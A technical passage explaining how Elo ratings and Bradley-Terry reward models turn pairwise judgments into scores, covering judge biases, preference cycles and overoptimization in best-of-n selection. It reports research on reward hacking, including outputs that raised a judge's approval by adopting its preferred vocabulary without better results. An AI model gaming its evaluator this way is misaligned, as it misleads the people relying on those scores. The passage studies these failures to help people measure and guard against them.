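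A network can learn from so few comparisons because it computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, rather than estimating N separate scores. If similar texts should have similar scores, a comparison between two letters also helps the network score thousands of others. The idea predates language models. According to Sun and colleagues, Springall proposed in 1973 to compute Bradley-Terry scores as a weighted sum of known features, which also gives a score to a team that has not yet played.

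Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks. They assume that the true score is a smooth function of the embedding, that the network is of a suitable size, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. As the number of comparisons grows, the predicted preference probabilities then approach the true ones, and the predicted differences between scores approach the true differences over most of the embedding space. The bound on the difference in scores is weaker when one response nearly always wins, so comparisons between responses of similar quality are more useful for estimating that difference.

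The theorem shows why sparse comparisons can suffice, but it is less useful for estimating how many a developer needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in the predicted probabilities falls at least as fast as n^(−a/(a + d)), where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding and a grows with the smoothness of the true score. With a = 4 and d = 4, this rate is 1/√n. With a = 4 and d = 1,000, the exponent is about −0.004, and the guaranteed improvement is negligible for any realistic n. Reward models work far better than that in practice, presumably because judges' preferences depend on far fewer features than an embedding has dimensions. The guarantee also covers only average error on comparisons like those in the training data, not extrapolation error on new kinds of text.

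Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model needs *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks pairs the same way as the true score does, but not accurate probabilities. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the choice in best-of-n selection unchanged. The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to achieve this consistency. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and to use its output as the score. In the 2025 version of the paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton tested both approaches in more than 12,000 set-ups with six language models and two datasets, and report that the classifier is an effective alternative.

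Likewise, Elo's scale of 400 and starting rating of 1000 don't affect which draft ranks first, though noise of 75 points can change the order. The size of the gaps between scores does matter when a procedure averages scores over several prompts, or weighs a score against a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

### Closing the gap from both sides

The simple reward model from the previous section shows how extrapolation can go wrong. It gave letters to a landlord 0.5 for each lease clause cited and 0.076 for each hundred words. A letter that cites 40 clauses in 2,000 words would score 21.5, against 0.7 for draft A, so the model would predict that it beats A with odds of about a billion to one. A judge would probably not finish reading it. In an Elo table, the same letter would start at the default rating and drop after its first loss.

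Developers can correct this by collecting the judge's verdicts on new samples and refitting the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. But refitting on the new sample alone can make the model worse. One gradient step on the judge's verdict against the 40-clause letter, with the learning rate used before, would move the weight per clause from 0.5 to about −6.7, and the model would then score letters that cite no clauses above those that cite any. The refit has to include the old comparisons, and the model has to be flexible enough to represent a feature that helps only up to a point. Between refits, the model still extrapolates, and selection can still favour kinds of candidates on which nobody has checked the model's scores.

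Another approach is to fit Elo ratings first and then train a network to predict them. Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025), in *zELO*, did this at the search company ZeroEntropy to build rerankers, models that score how relevant a document is to a query. For each of 112,000 queries, they took 100 candidate documents and had three language models judge one random pair. They trained a smaller model to imitate these verdicts and used it to judge many more pairs. Then they fitted a rating to each document and trained the final network to predict the rating from the query and document alone, by minimising squared error. The final network can score a document that has never been compared with another.

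Pipitone and colleagues rated 100 documents per query using 400 matches, about 8% of the 4,950 possible pairs. They arranged all the documents in a random circle four times, each time comparing every document with its two neighbours, so that each document was in eight matches and a short chain of matches connected any two. This approximated the ratings from a full tournament faster and more stably than random pairs did. It also did better than a method that matched documents with similar current ratings.

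*zELO* also uses "Elo" to mean ratings fitted to all the matches at once, and its final version used Thurstone's normal curve because it fitted the verdicts better. The team also tried training a network directly on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. A colleague of co-founder ghita_ writes in ghita_'s forum thread, *Improving search ranking with chess Elo scores*, that predicting the fitted ratings worked "equally well", and in another comment that it worked even better. Neither comment gives figures, but one would expect two ways of estimating the same latent scores to perform similarly.

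In the company's own tests, its larger reranker beat commercial rivals, scoring 0.768 against 0.709 for Cohere's model on a measure of the top ten results where 1 is perfect. These tests compare whole products, so they do not show how much the ratings contributed. Pipitone and colleagues also describe a form of refitting. When the network gave too low a rank to the document that human annotators liked best, the researchers had the language models compare that document with the one just above it, added the verdict to the old ones, and repeated the whole process. They give no figures for the network before and after this step.

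A network trained on Elo ratings inherits the ratings' errors and adds extrapolation error. In this case the judge of most matches was also a trained network, which could misjudge unfamiliar documents, as can any language model used as a judge. An Elo table does not extrapolate, but the judge that compares each new candidate may have to, and any resulting mistakes count as judge error. Having the judge compare new candidates therefore helps only to the extent that it judges unusual ones more accurately than a frozen reward model does.

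The table sets each difference against the error it changes.

| Difference | Elo table | Reward model | Error it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Constant, so ratings keep fluctuating | Usually shrinks during training | Estimation error |
| Order of matches | Recent results count more | Shuffling and batches reduce the effect | Estimation error |
| Data per candidate | Needs many matches for each one | Often one match, with information shared through the weights | Estimation error |
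| Missing links | Groups that never meet are not comparable | Prompts are not comparable unless comparisons cross them | Estimation error |
| New candidate | Default rating until it has played enough matches | Immediate score from its text | Estimation error for Elo, extrapolation error for the reward model |
| Fresh verdicts | Part of every update | Only when developers refit | Extrapolation error |
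| Unusual candidate | The judge must assess it directly | The judge may never see it | Judge error for Elo, extrapolation error for the reward model |

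## What the fitted score measures

If the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is no estimation error, each candidate's score is the judge's latent preference for it, including any part of that preference unrelated to quality.

### A judge who likes length

Suppose letter A has a true quality of 1.0 and letter B has 0.6, in units of θ. The judge assesses quality correctly but adds 0.5 to B because it is longer. The judge therefore compares 1.0 with 1.1, so B wins 52.5% of matches and settles about 17 points ahead. Without the length bonus, A would win 60% of matches and finish about 70 points ahead.

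More matches only make the wrong result more certain. The chance that A has won more often than B is about 27% after 100 matches, about 5% after 1,000, and less than one in a million after 10,000. In an Elo system with K = 32, A would be ahead about 40% of the time no matter how many matches were played, but only because the noise of 75 points is much larger than the gap of 17. The same noise would hide a real 17-point difference in quality.

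No analysis of the verdicts alone can reveal the bias. An unbiased judge comparing A with a letter whose true quality was 1.1 would produce the same win rates, so the Bradley-Terry model fits both cases perfectly. Telling them apart requires information from outside the matches, such as which letter gets the deposit back. A reward model trained on these verdicts has the same problem. It can also learn to add a bonus for length, and will then add it to the scores of long letters the judge has never read.

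*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases of language-model judges, including preferences for long answers and for the judge's own output, and sensitivity to the order of presentation. If only some of the drafts come from the judge's own model, self-preference raises their scores relative to the others, just as a preference for length raises the scores of long drafts. If all the drafts come from that model and the bonus is the same for each, it cancels out, because only differences between scores matter.

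Suppose the judge also has a position bias and adds 1.0 to whichever letter it reads first. If B always comes first, it leads by 191 points. If the order alternates, B wins 75% of the matches in which it comes first and 29% of the others, or 52.0% overall, so its lead is about 14 points instead of 17. Alternating the order removes the unfair advantage but makes the verdicts noisier, so more matches are needed to separate the letters.

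*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured position bias in two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the stronger GPT-4-Turbo. For each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, the judges compared answers from three chatbots at a time, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one of the three preferences flipped with the order on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. Both models are now old, so these results show how large the bias can be but don't measure it in current judges.

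The same experiments give indirect evidence of length bias. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's ranking of 20 chatbots with the ranking from human votes in Chatbot Arena. When they adjusted the judge's preferences to account for response length, the rank correlation rose from 0.854 to 0.964. But the Arena ranking they used was already adjusted for style, so some of the improvement may come from applying similar corrections to both rankings.

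### Judges who fit no single scale

So far the judge has had a consistent scale, although not the one the designer wanted. Some judges have no consistent scale. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. This can happen if the judge attends to whatever differs most between the two letters being compared, and A is clearer than B, B is more polite than C, and C has better evidence than A.

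Each of the three letters wins 70% of its matches against one rival and 30% against the other, so their ratings are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Every prediction is off by 20 percentage points, and adding more matches does not reduce this error. The average loss stays at 0.693 per match, while predicting the true percentages would bring it down to 0.611.

Statisticians call this *misspecification*, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. It is separate from the three errors described at the start. More matches do not reduce it, as they would estimation error, and it can occur without judge error, because a judge can have good reasons for each of the three preferences. Elo tables and reward models both have this problem because they give each candidate a single number.

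A judge's preferences can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 69% of the time. A judge who picks A over C only 60% of the time still ranks A above B and B above C, but does not fit the model. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) treats such data as the sum of a part that follows a single scale and a cyclic part, with cycles appearing only when the cyclic part dominates. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) proposes estimating both parts. This describes the judge better, but if the preferences form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them.

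### The score depends on the pool and the pairings

Suppose someone adds an exact copy of A to the three letters in the cycle, and all four meet equally often. The copies split their matches evenly. C now averages 1.7 wins per full round (0.7 against each copy of A and 0.3 against B), each A averages 1.5, and B averages 1.3. C now ranks first and B last, although B still beats C 70% of the time and neither letter has changed.

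As the number of copies of A grows, C's rating rises toward 147 points above A's and B's falls toward 147 below. At those limits, the model gives B about a 16% chance of beating C, while the true chance is 70%. Near-copies are common in evolutionary search, so a successful family of drafts can raise the rating of any draft that beats it.

The fitted score can also depend on how the pairings are chosen. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) studies the final Elo ratings, the ratings at which the expected change is zero. If the pool is connected and the chance of each pairing stays fixed, exactly one such set of ratings exists, up to an added constant, and it is the maximum-likelihood fit. But if the win probabilities do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, there are always two ways of choosing the pairings that lead to different final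 ratings.

The proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect the pool. In these schedules, exactly one chain of matches links each pair of candidates, and the rating gap between the two is the sum of the gaps along the chain. The table applies this to the cycle, with an average rating of 1000.

| Matches played | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs, equally often | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
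| All pairs, with a copy of A in the pool | 1000 | 965 | 1035 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 1147 | 1000 | 853 |
| Only B–C and C–A | 853 | 1147 | 1000 |
| Only C–A and A–B | 1000 | 853 | 1147 |

Any of the three letters can finish first, depending on which pair is never compared. When a system matches candidates with similar current ratings, the results also change later pairings, which in turn affect the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues link this feedback to an earlier finding that ratings may never converge under such matching.

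A leaderboard that compares every chatbot with one fixed baseline also uses a minimal schedule. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 chatbots as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout. Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance among chatbots of similar strength. When every chatbot was compared with every other, agreement with human votes rose only from 0.950 to 0.964 with the length correction in place.

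### Why total wins decide the order

If every pair meets equally often, the final ratings put candidates in order of total wins, whether or not the judge fits the model. Let W_i be the number of wins that i expects in one full round, which at the final ratings equals the sum of its predicted chances against all its rivals. Adding one half to both sides, as if i had also played itself, gives

W_i + ½ = Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j)

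where r is the final rating in units of θ and j now runs over the whole pool, including i. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r_i for every candidate. More wins therefore always mean a higher rating.

Ranking by average win rate is an old voting method called the Borda count. In its usual form, each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets a point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that reward models rank options the same way. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score. The result holds even if the people making the comparisons have different tastes or apply different criteria.

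Developers usually compare responses from a chatbot, which writes some kinds of answer far more often than others. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the same chatbot, the argument above still works with weighted sums, and an ideal reward model ranks responses by how often they beat a random response from that chatbot. Its scores can then depend on the pool, just as Elo ratings do.

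The average win rate can be a poor guide to average benefit because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students about college and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users are from richer families and prefer other information. The grant information then scores about 241 points below the alternative. If showing it benefits each poorer student by 10 units and harms each of the others by 1 unit in wasted time, it has the higher average value (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2).

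They also tested this in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are worth exactly their number. The rest are equally likely to be worth twice their number or nothing, so every option's average value still equals its number, and option 1 has the highest average. But option 1 has an average win rate of only 0.55, the same as option 0.45, because it is worth nothing half the time. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates rather than the average values.

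The two orders agree when the random variation in value is the same for every option, except for some unusual distributions of that variation. But in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

Combining criteria has a similar effect in real training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. The combined model's input did not include the criterion used in each comparison, so it had to fit one score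 to two conflicting sets of preferences.

### When the majority's choice comes second

A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. Elo may not rank such a candidate first, though many people would expect a good rating system to do so. Lanctot and colleagues give an example with five voters, two of whom rank the candidates A, B, C and three of whom rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to none. Over all pairs, A has seven wins, C has six and B has two, so A gets the highest Elo rating.

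Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts A about 53 points above C, which corresponds to a 58% chance that A beats C, but A wins only 40% of the votes between them. Without B, which loses to both A and C, C would rank first.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the ranking. Every voter puts A first or second, while two of the five put C last. Someone choosing a letter to send to a varied group of landlords might reasonably prefer A. Someone who wants the letter that most judges would pick over any alternative should choose C. Lanctot and colleagues want a ranking that favors C in this case. They prove that their loss without the logarithm gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating if the fitting procedure finds the lowest loss. The procedure may fail to find it because their loss can have several local minima, whereas the Elo loss has a single minimum that is easy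 to find.

### Cycles in language-model judges

How much this matters depends on how often judges have cyclic preferences. Researchers usually measure that frequency by taking sets of three answers to the same question and counting how often the judge's choices form a cycle. A judge that flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

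In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three chatbots it compared. Cycles were most common when all three were of similar strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the rate expected from coin flips. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, gives rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

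Position bias explains only some of these cycles. GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles on instructions where its verdict changed with the order of the answers, but some appeared even where all three verdicts stayed the same in both orders. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

Averaging over many instructions makes cycles much rarer. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole test set, using both answer orders, they found no cycles among the 20 chatbots. The results still departed slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo, here as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72% of the time. Cycles are thus unlikely to be much of a problem for ratings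 of whole chatbots, but ratings of individual letters or answers benefit less from averaging.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports cycles for individual documents. Four fairly small judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. In the worst case, 30% of a document's triples were cycles. A low average can therefore hide documents on which the judge's ranking is largely arbitrary.

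Gupta and Kumar also compared the judges' rankings of the eight summarising systems with human rankings. For all four judges, ranking by total wins and ranking by Bradley-Terry scores agreed with humans equally well, as expected when every pair is compared equally often. Methods designed to resolve cycles did no better overall. Judges with fewer cycles did not reliably agree better with humans. The judge with the fewest had a rank correlation of 0.571 with humans, against 0.714 for GPT-4o-mini, which had more. With eight systems, that difference amounts to only two pairs of systems, so it is weak evidence about which judge is better.

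The *coefficient of consistency* is a standard summary of cycles. It equals 1 when there are none and 0 when there are as many as possible. In a large pool it is about one minus four times the share of triples that form cycles, so a judge that flips coins scores near zero. Pokharel and colleagues recommend calculating it before relying on a judge's ranking, and also rerunning the whole ranking to see whether it changes. A judge that made up a random order for each run and stuck to it would score 1 every time, but its rankings would change between runs. In their tests on allocating housing support and emergency care, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen gave the most similar rankings across runs. As they point out, neither check can detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. The judge who liked long letters would pass both with enough matches.

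Cycles could come from random noise around a single scale, in which case more matches would remove them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation with seven open-weight language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. Each pair appeared repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

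If a model's choices come from a single scale with independent noise, and it usually picks i over j and j over k, then it must pick i over k at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule by more than chance would allow, even within a single wording and order. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

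Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model behaves as if it contained several consistent rankings and picked one of them for each answer. A statistical model of this kind often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. If that is right, one language model resembles the mixed group of annotators in the Pell Grant example, and Elo ratings computed from its judgments average over different points of view. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced a single ranking, so something else must cause the violations there. The tasks also did not involve grading AI output, and judges may behave differently when grading it.

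### Fixed rules as judges

A fixed rule can decide a match without a judge's opinion. Checkmate decides a chess game, and a hidden test suite can decide which of two programs is better. The mathematics is the same, but the gap between the rule and what the designer wants takes the place of judge error.

A chess rating measures the right thing for predicting who will win, because checkmate is a win by definition. If a federation wants to find the most instructive player for a television broadcast, there is a gap between what the rating measures and what the federation wants to know.

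A hidden test suite usually measures correctness imperfectly. Suppose a company wants a program that calculates delivery dates, and tests it on 200 examples, none involving 29 February. Program P passes all 200 but crashes on leap days. Program Q handles every date correctly but fails one test because the expected answer has a typo. If the program that passes more tests wins, P beats Q in every match, and P's Elo lead keeps growing as the match is repeated.

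The gap is small when the tests are numerous, correct and similar to the program's future work, and the designer cares only about passing them. It is larger when the tests leave out important cases, or when the designer also wants something the tests do not measure, such as code that other people can maintain. Hiding the tests prevents a programmer from writing code to fit them, but does not add the missing cases.

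A fixed rule does not guarantee a single scale either. Suppose programs A, B and C race on three tasks, and the faster program wins each match. They finish in the order A, B, C on the first task, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. If each match uses one task drawn at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. This is the same kind of cycle as in the judge's comparisons of the three letters. Comparing total running times would remove the cycle, since totals form a single scale, but the designer would then have to decide how much each task should count.

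Fixed rules can also measure how good language-model judges are. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) generated pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a deliberate flaw, such as an assistant contradicting itself. A judge had to pick the better conversation, find the turn with the flaw and name the type of flaw. Each attempt counted as a match between the judge and the pair of conversations, which the judge won only by getting all three answers right. The ratings of 21 judges covered nearly 1,200 Elo points, equivalent to odds of about 1,000 to one. The judges therefore differed greatly in how well they found flaws, but the ratings don't show how often they preferred the worse conversation, because a judge could pick the better one and still lose by naming the wrong type of flaw.

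The answer key in these matches is a fixed rule, and it contained mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that incorrect labels were concentrated among the pairs with the highest difficulty ratings. Almost every judge may be marked wrong on a pair because its flaw is subtle or because the key is wrong, and the pair's rating is the same in both cases. Human annotators checked pairs to help separate these cases, and the researchers removed the most difficult pairs from the benchmark.

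## What selection does to a fitted score

The top-rated candidate in a large pool is usually good, but it is usually overrated too. Its rating combines its true quality with errors from the judge and the fit, and those errors probably helped it reach the top. The error in the winner's favor grows with the size of the pool. Sometimes this only inflates the winner's rating. In other cases a larger pool produces a worse winner, which is called overoptimization.

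### The best of a thousand

Suppose a developer has rated 1,000 drafts of a letter, and each rating is a sum:

rating = true quality + judge error + estimation error

The three terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. True quality has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and each of the two errors has a variance of 0.5, so the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's rating averages about 4.58.

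Quality accounts for half the variance of the ratings, so it also accounts for half of the winner's lead. The winner's true quality averages 2.29, which is half its average rating. The other half comes equally from judge error and estimation error. A letter of that quality is still better than about 99% of the drafts, but the best draft in the pool has a quality of about 3.24.

Elo ratings can easily have this much estimation error. At K = 32, noise gives a rating a standard deviation of about 53 points, which matches the example if true quality has a standard deviation of 75 points. The winner's rating would then be about 340 points above the average draft's, but its true quality would be only about 170 points above average.

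| Judge | Matches | Winner's rating | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | Few | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Imperfect | Unlimited | 3.97 | 2.65 |
| Perfect | Few | 3.97 | 2.65 |
| Perfect | Unlimited | 3.24 | 3.24 |

With unlimited matches, all fitted together, the winning draft has a lower rating but is better, so a developer who tracked only the top rating would mistake the improvement for a decline. The additional matches close only slightly more than a third of the gap between the winner and the best draft, and the rest is due to judge error.

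Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for best-of-n selection. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in AI models that control robots, where selection increasingly favours candidates with over-optimistic scores as the number of candidates grows.

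In the example, selecting by rating captures 71% of the gain that perfect selection would bring (2.29 out of 3.24). With normal errors, this share equals the correlation between rating and quality among the candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the share and the correlation for a language-model judge that chose among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, and selecting by them captured 21% of the possible gain. The scores were so coarse that 67% of pairs tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%. This is a good reason to collect direct comparisons instead of individual scores, whatever method then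 turns the results into ratings.

### Why normal errors never lower quality

The winner's true quality averages 1.09 with 10 drafts in the pool, 1.77 with 100, and 3.44 with a million. At every pool size, the winner's rating is on average twice its true quality, but a larger pool still gives a better letter on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule behind this. For normal quality and independent normal errors, all averaging zero,

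average quality at rating r = r × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(errors))

The right-hand side rises with r, so a higher rating always means higher expected quality. Halving every rating in the example would remove the exaggeration, but the same draft would still win.

This happens because the normal curve thins out so quickly. Quality and the two errors combined each have a standard deviation of 1. A draft of average quality needs a combined error of at least 6 to reach a rating of 6, which happens about once in a billion drafts. Quality and error both exceed 3 about once in 550,000 drafts, so very high ratings usually come from a mixture of high quality and large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that even without an exactly normal curve, the average quality of candidates above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided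 that errors are independent of quality, quality has no upper limit, and large errors become rare fast enough.

### What makes quality fall

Suppose that one draft in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge rank the draft above every draft that lacks the phrase. The table gives the winner's average quality when the phrase has no effect on quality, and when it lowers quality by 3 because it angers the landlord.

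| Drafts in the pool | No such phrase | Harmless phrase | Phrase that costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.13 | −0.77 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 1.06 | −1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 1.77 | −1.23 |

A pool of 1,000 drafts has a 10% chance of containing the phrase, and a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Even a harmless phrase then halves the winner's quality, because the judge stops choosing on merit. Quality recovers only when the pool contains many drafts with the phrase and the judge can choose among them. The damaging phrase makes the winner worse than a draft picked at random. More matches would not help, because the error comes from the judge.

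A developer who tested only pools of up to 1,000 drafts would see quality still rising in every column. Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns that can occur as n grows: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and steady decline. They also state a theorem that best-of-n quality has at most one turning point. This holds if average quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, but it doesn't hold in general, because the harmless phrase produces two.

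*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real case similar to the harmless phrase. After a prompt change, a judge approved the reasoning in 80.0% of outputs, up from 23.1%, because the outputs adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Selection can also fail without any identifiable trick if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal or exponential curve. A very high rating then most likely reflects an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are independent of quality, and extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, the average quality of candidates above a rating threshold falls back to the pool's average as the threshold rises. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that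 a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Selection then leaves the developer no better or worse off than a random choice.

Reinforcement learning is more exposed to heavy tails than best-of-n. Kwa and colleagues show that a trained model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by very rarely producing extreme outputs, while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero. Best-of-n can only return an output it has sampled. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of distributions, the best-of-n score grows no faster than a power of log n, and concludes that the method avoids the severe form of the problem.

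Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly close to normal, so they suspect that quality falls in practice because errors depend on quality. Their example can be adapted to letters. Suppose the judge rates very good and very bad drafts exactly, but its errors on ordinary drafts, those within one standard deviation of the average, have a standard deviation of 2. Drafts rated above 1 then have an average quality of about 0.74, but drafts rated above 3 average only about 0.34, since most of them are ordinary drafts with a large error. As the threshold rises further, the average rises towards 1, because even among ordinary drafts the better ones are more likely to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. With either limit, the average stays below the quality of the best letters.

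*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case, in which answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w), but the scores of wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the standard deviations are 1.5 and 1, a one-point difference in average score gives n* of about 7, and a two-point difference gives about 3,000. So a moderately better judge can make a much larger pool safe. A rating system can create this kind of imbalance itself when it fits all matches at once, because drafts with few matches have the noisiest ratings and so appear too often at the top.

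No single match can push an Elo rating to an extreme value, because each match moves it by at most K points. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But a bound doesn't protect someone who keeps only the top-rated draft, because the draft with the irresistible phrase is kept whether it leads by 10 points or 10,000.

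How bad the outcome can get depends on what the search can reach. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent capable enough to bring about whichever outcome scores highest on a fixed, imperfect objective. They assume that most possible outcomes are far worse than the present, and give conditions under which strong optimization does much more harm than acting at random. A best-of-n search over letters can reach far less than such an agent, because it only chooses among letters the original system would write anyway. An evolutionary search that keeps rewriting its winners can move much further from those letters.

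### Measurements against a fixed gold model

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in language models in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then selected responses by proxy score and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

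With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score relative to the starting model followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of 10, and found that the formula still fitted.

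The α term resembles the effect in the thousand-drafts example. The best of n normal draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so with normal errors quality grows about in proportion to d and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extrapolation error, which is also the problem with the 40-clause letter.

The paper's sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrate the problem. The answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" out of 10 responses, and one about a tornado out of 100. The proxy model gave the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, while the gold model gave them 0.48 and −0.34. Single questions don't follow the formulas, however, and the top answer out of 30,000, about a pothole, had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

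Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and had smaller values of β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many new comparisons improved it substantially. When a larger model wrote the responses, selection improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

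The gold model both supplied the labels and graded the outcome, so judge error was zero by construction, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their curves show only the effects of a network imitating the judge imperfectly, not of errors by the judge itself.

### How comparisons limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence (not the Elo K-factor).

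They derive this from a simple model. Possible responses have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ, and each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. A judge compares M pairs, and a selection rule then uses the verdicts to choose among the candidates for a new prompt. However the rule uses the verdicts,

average gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

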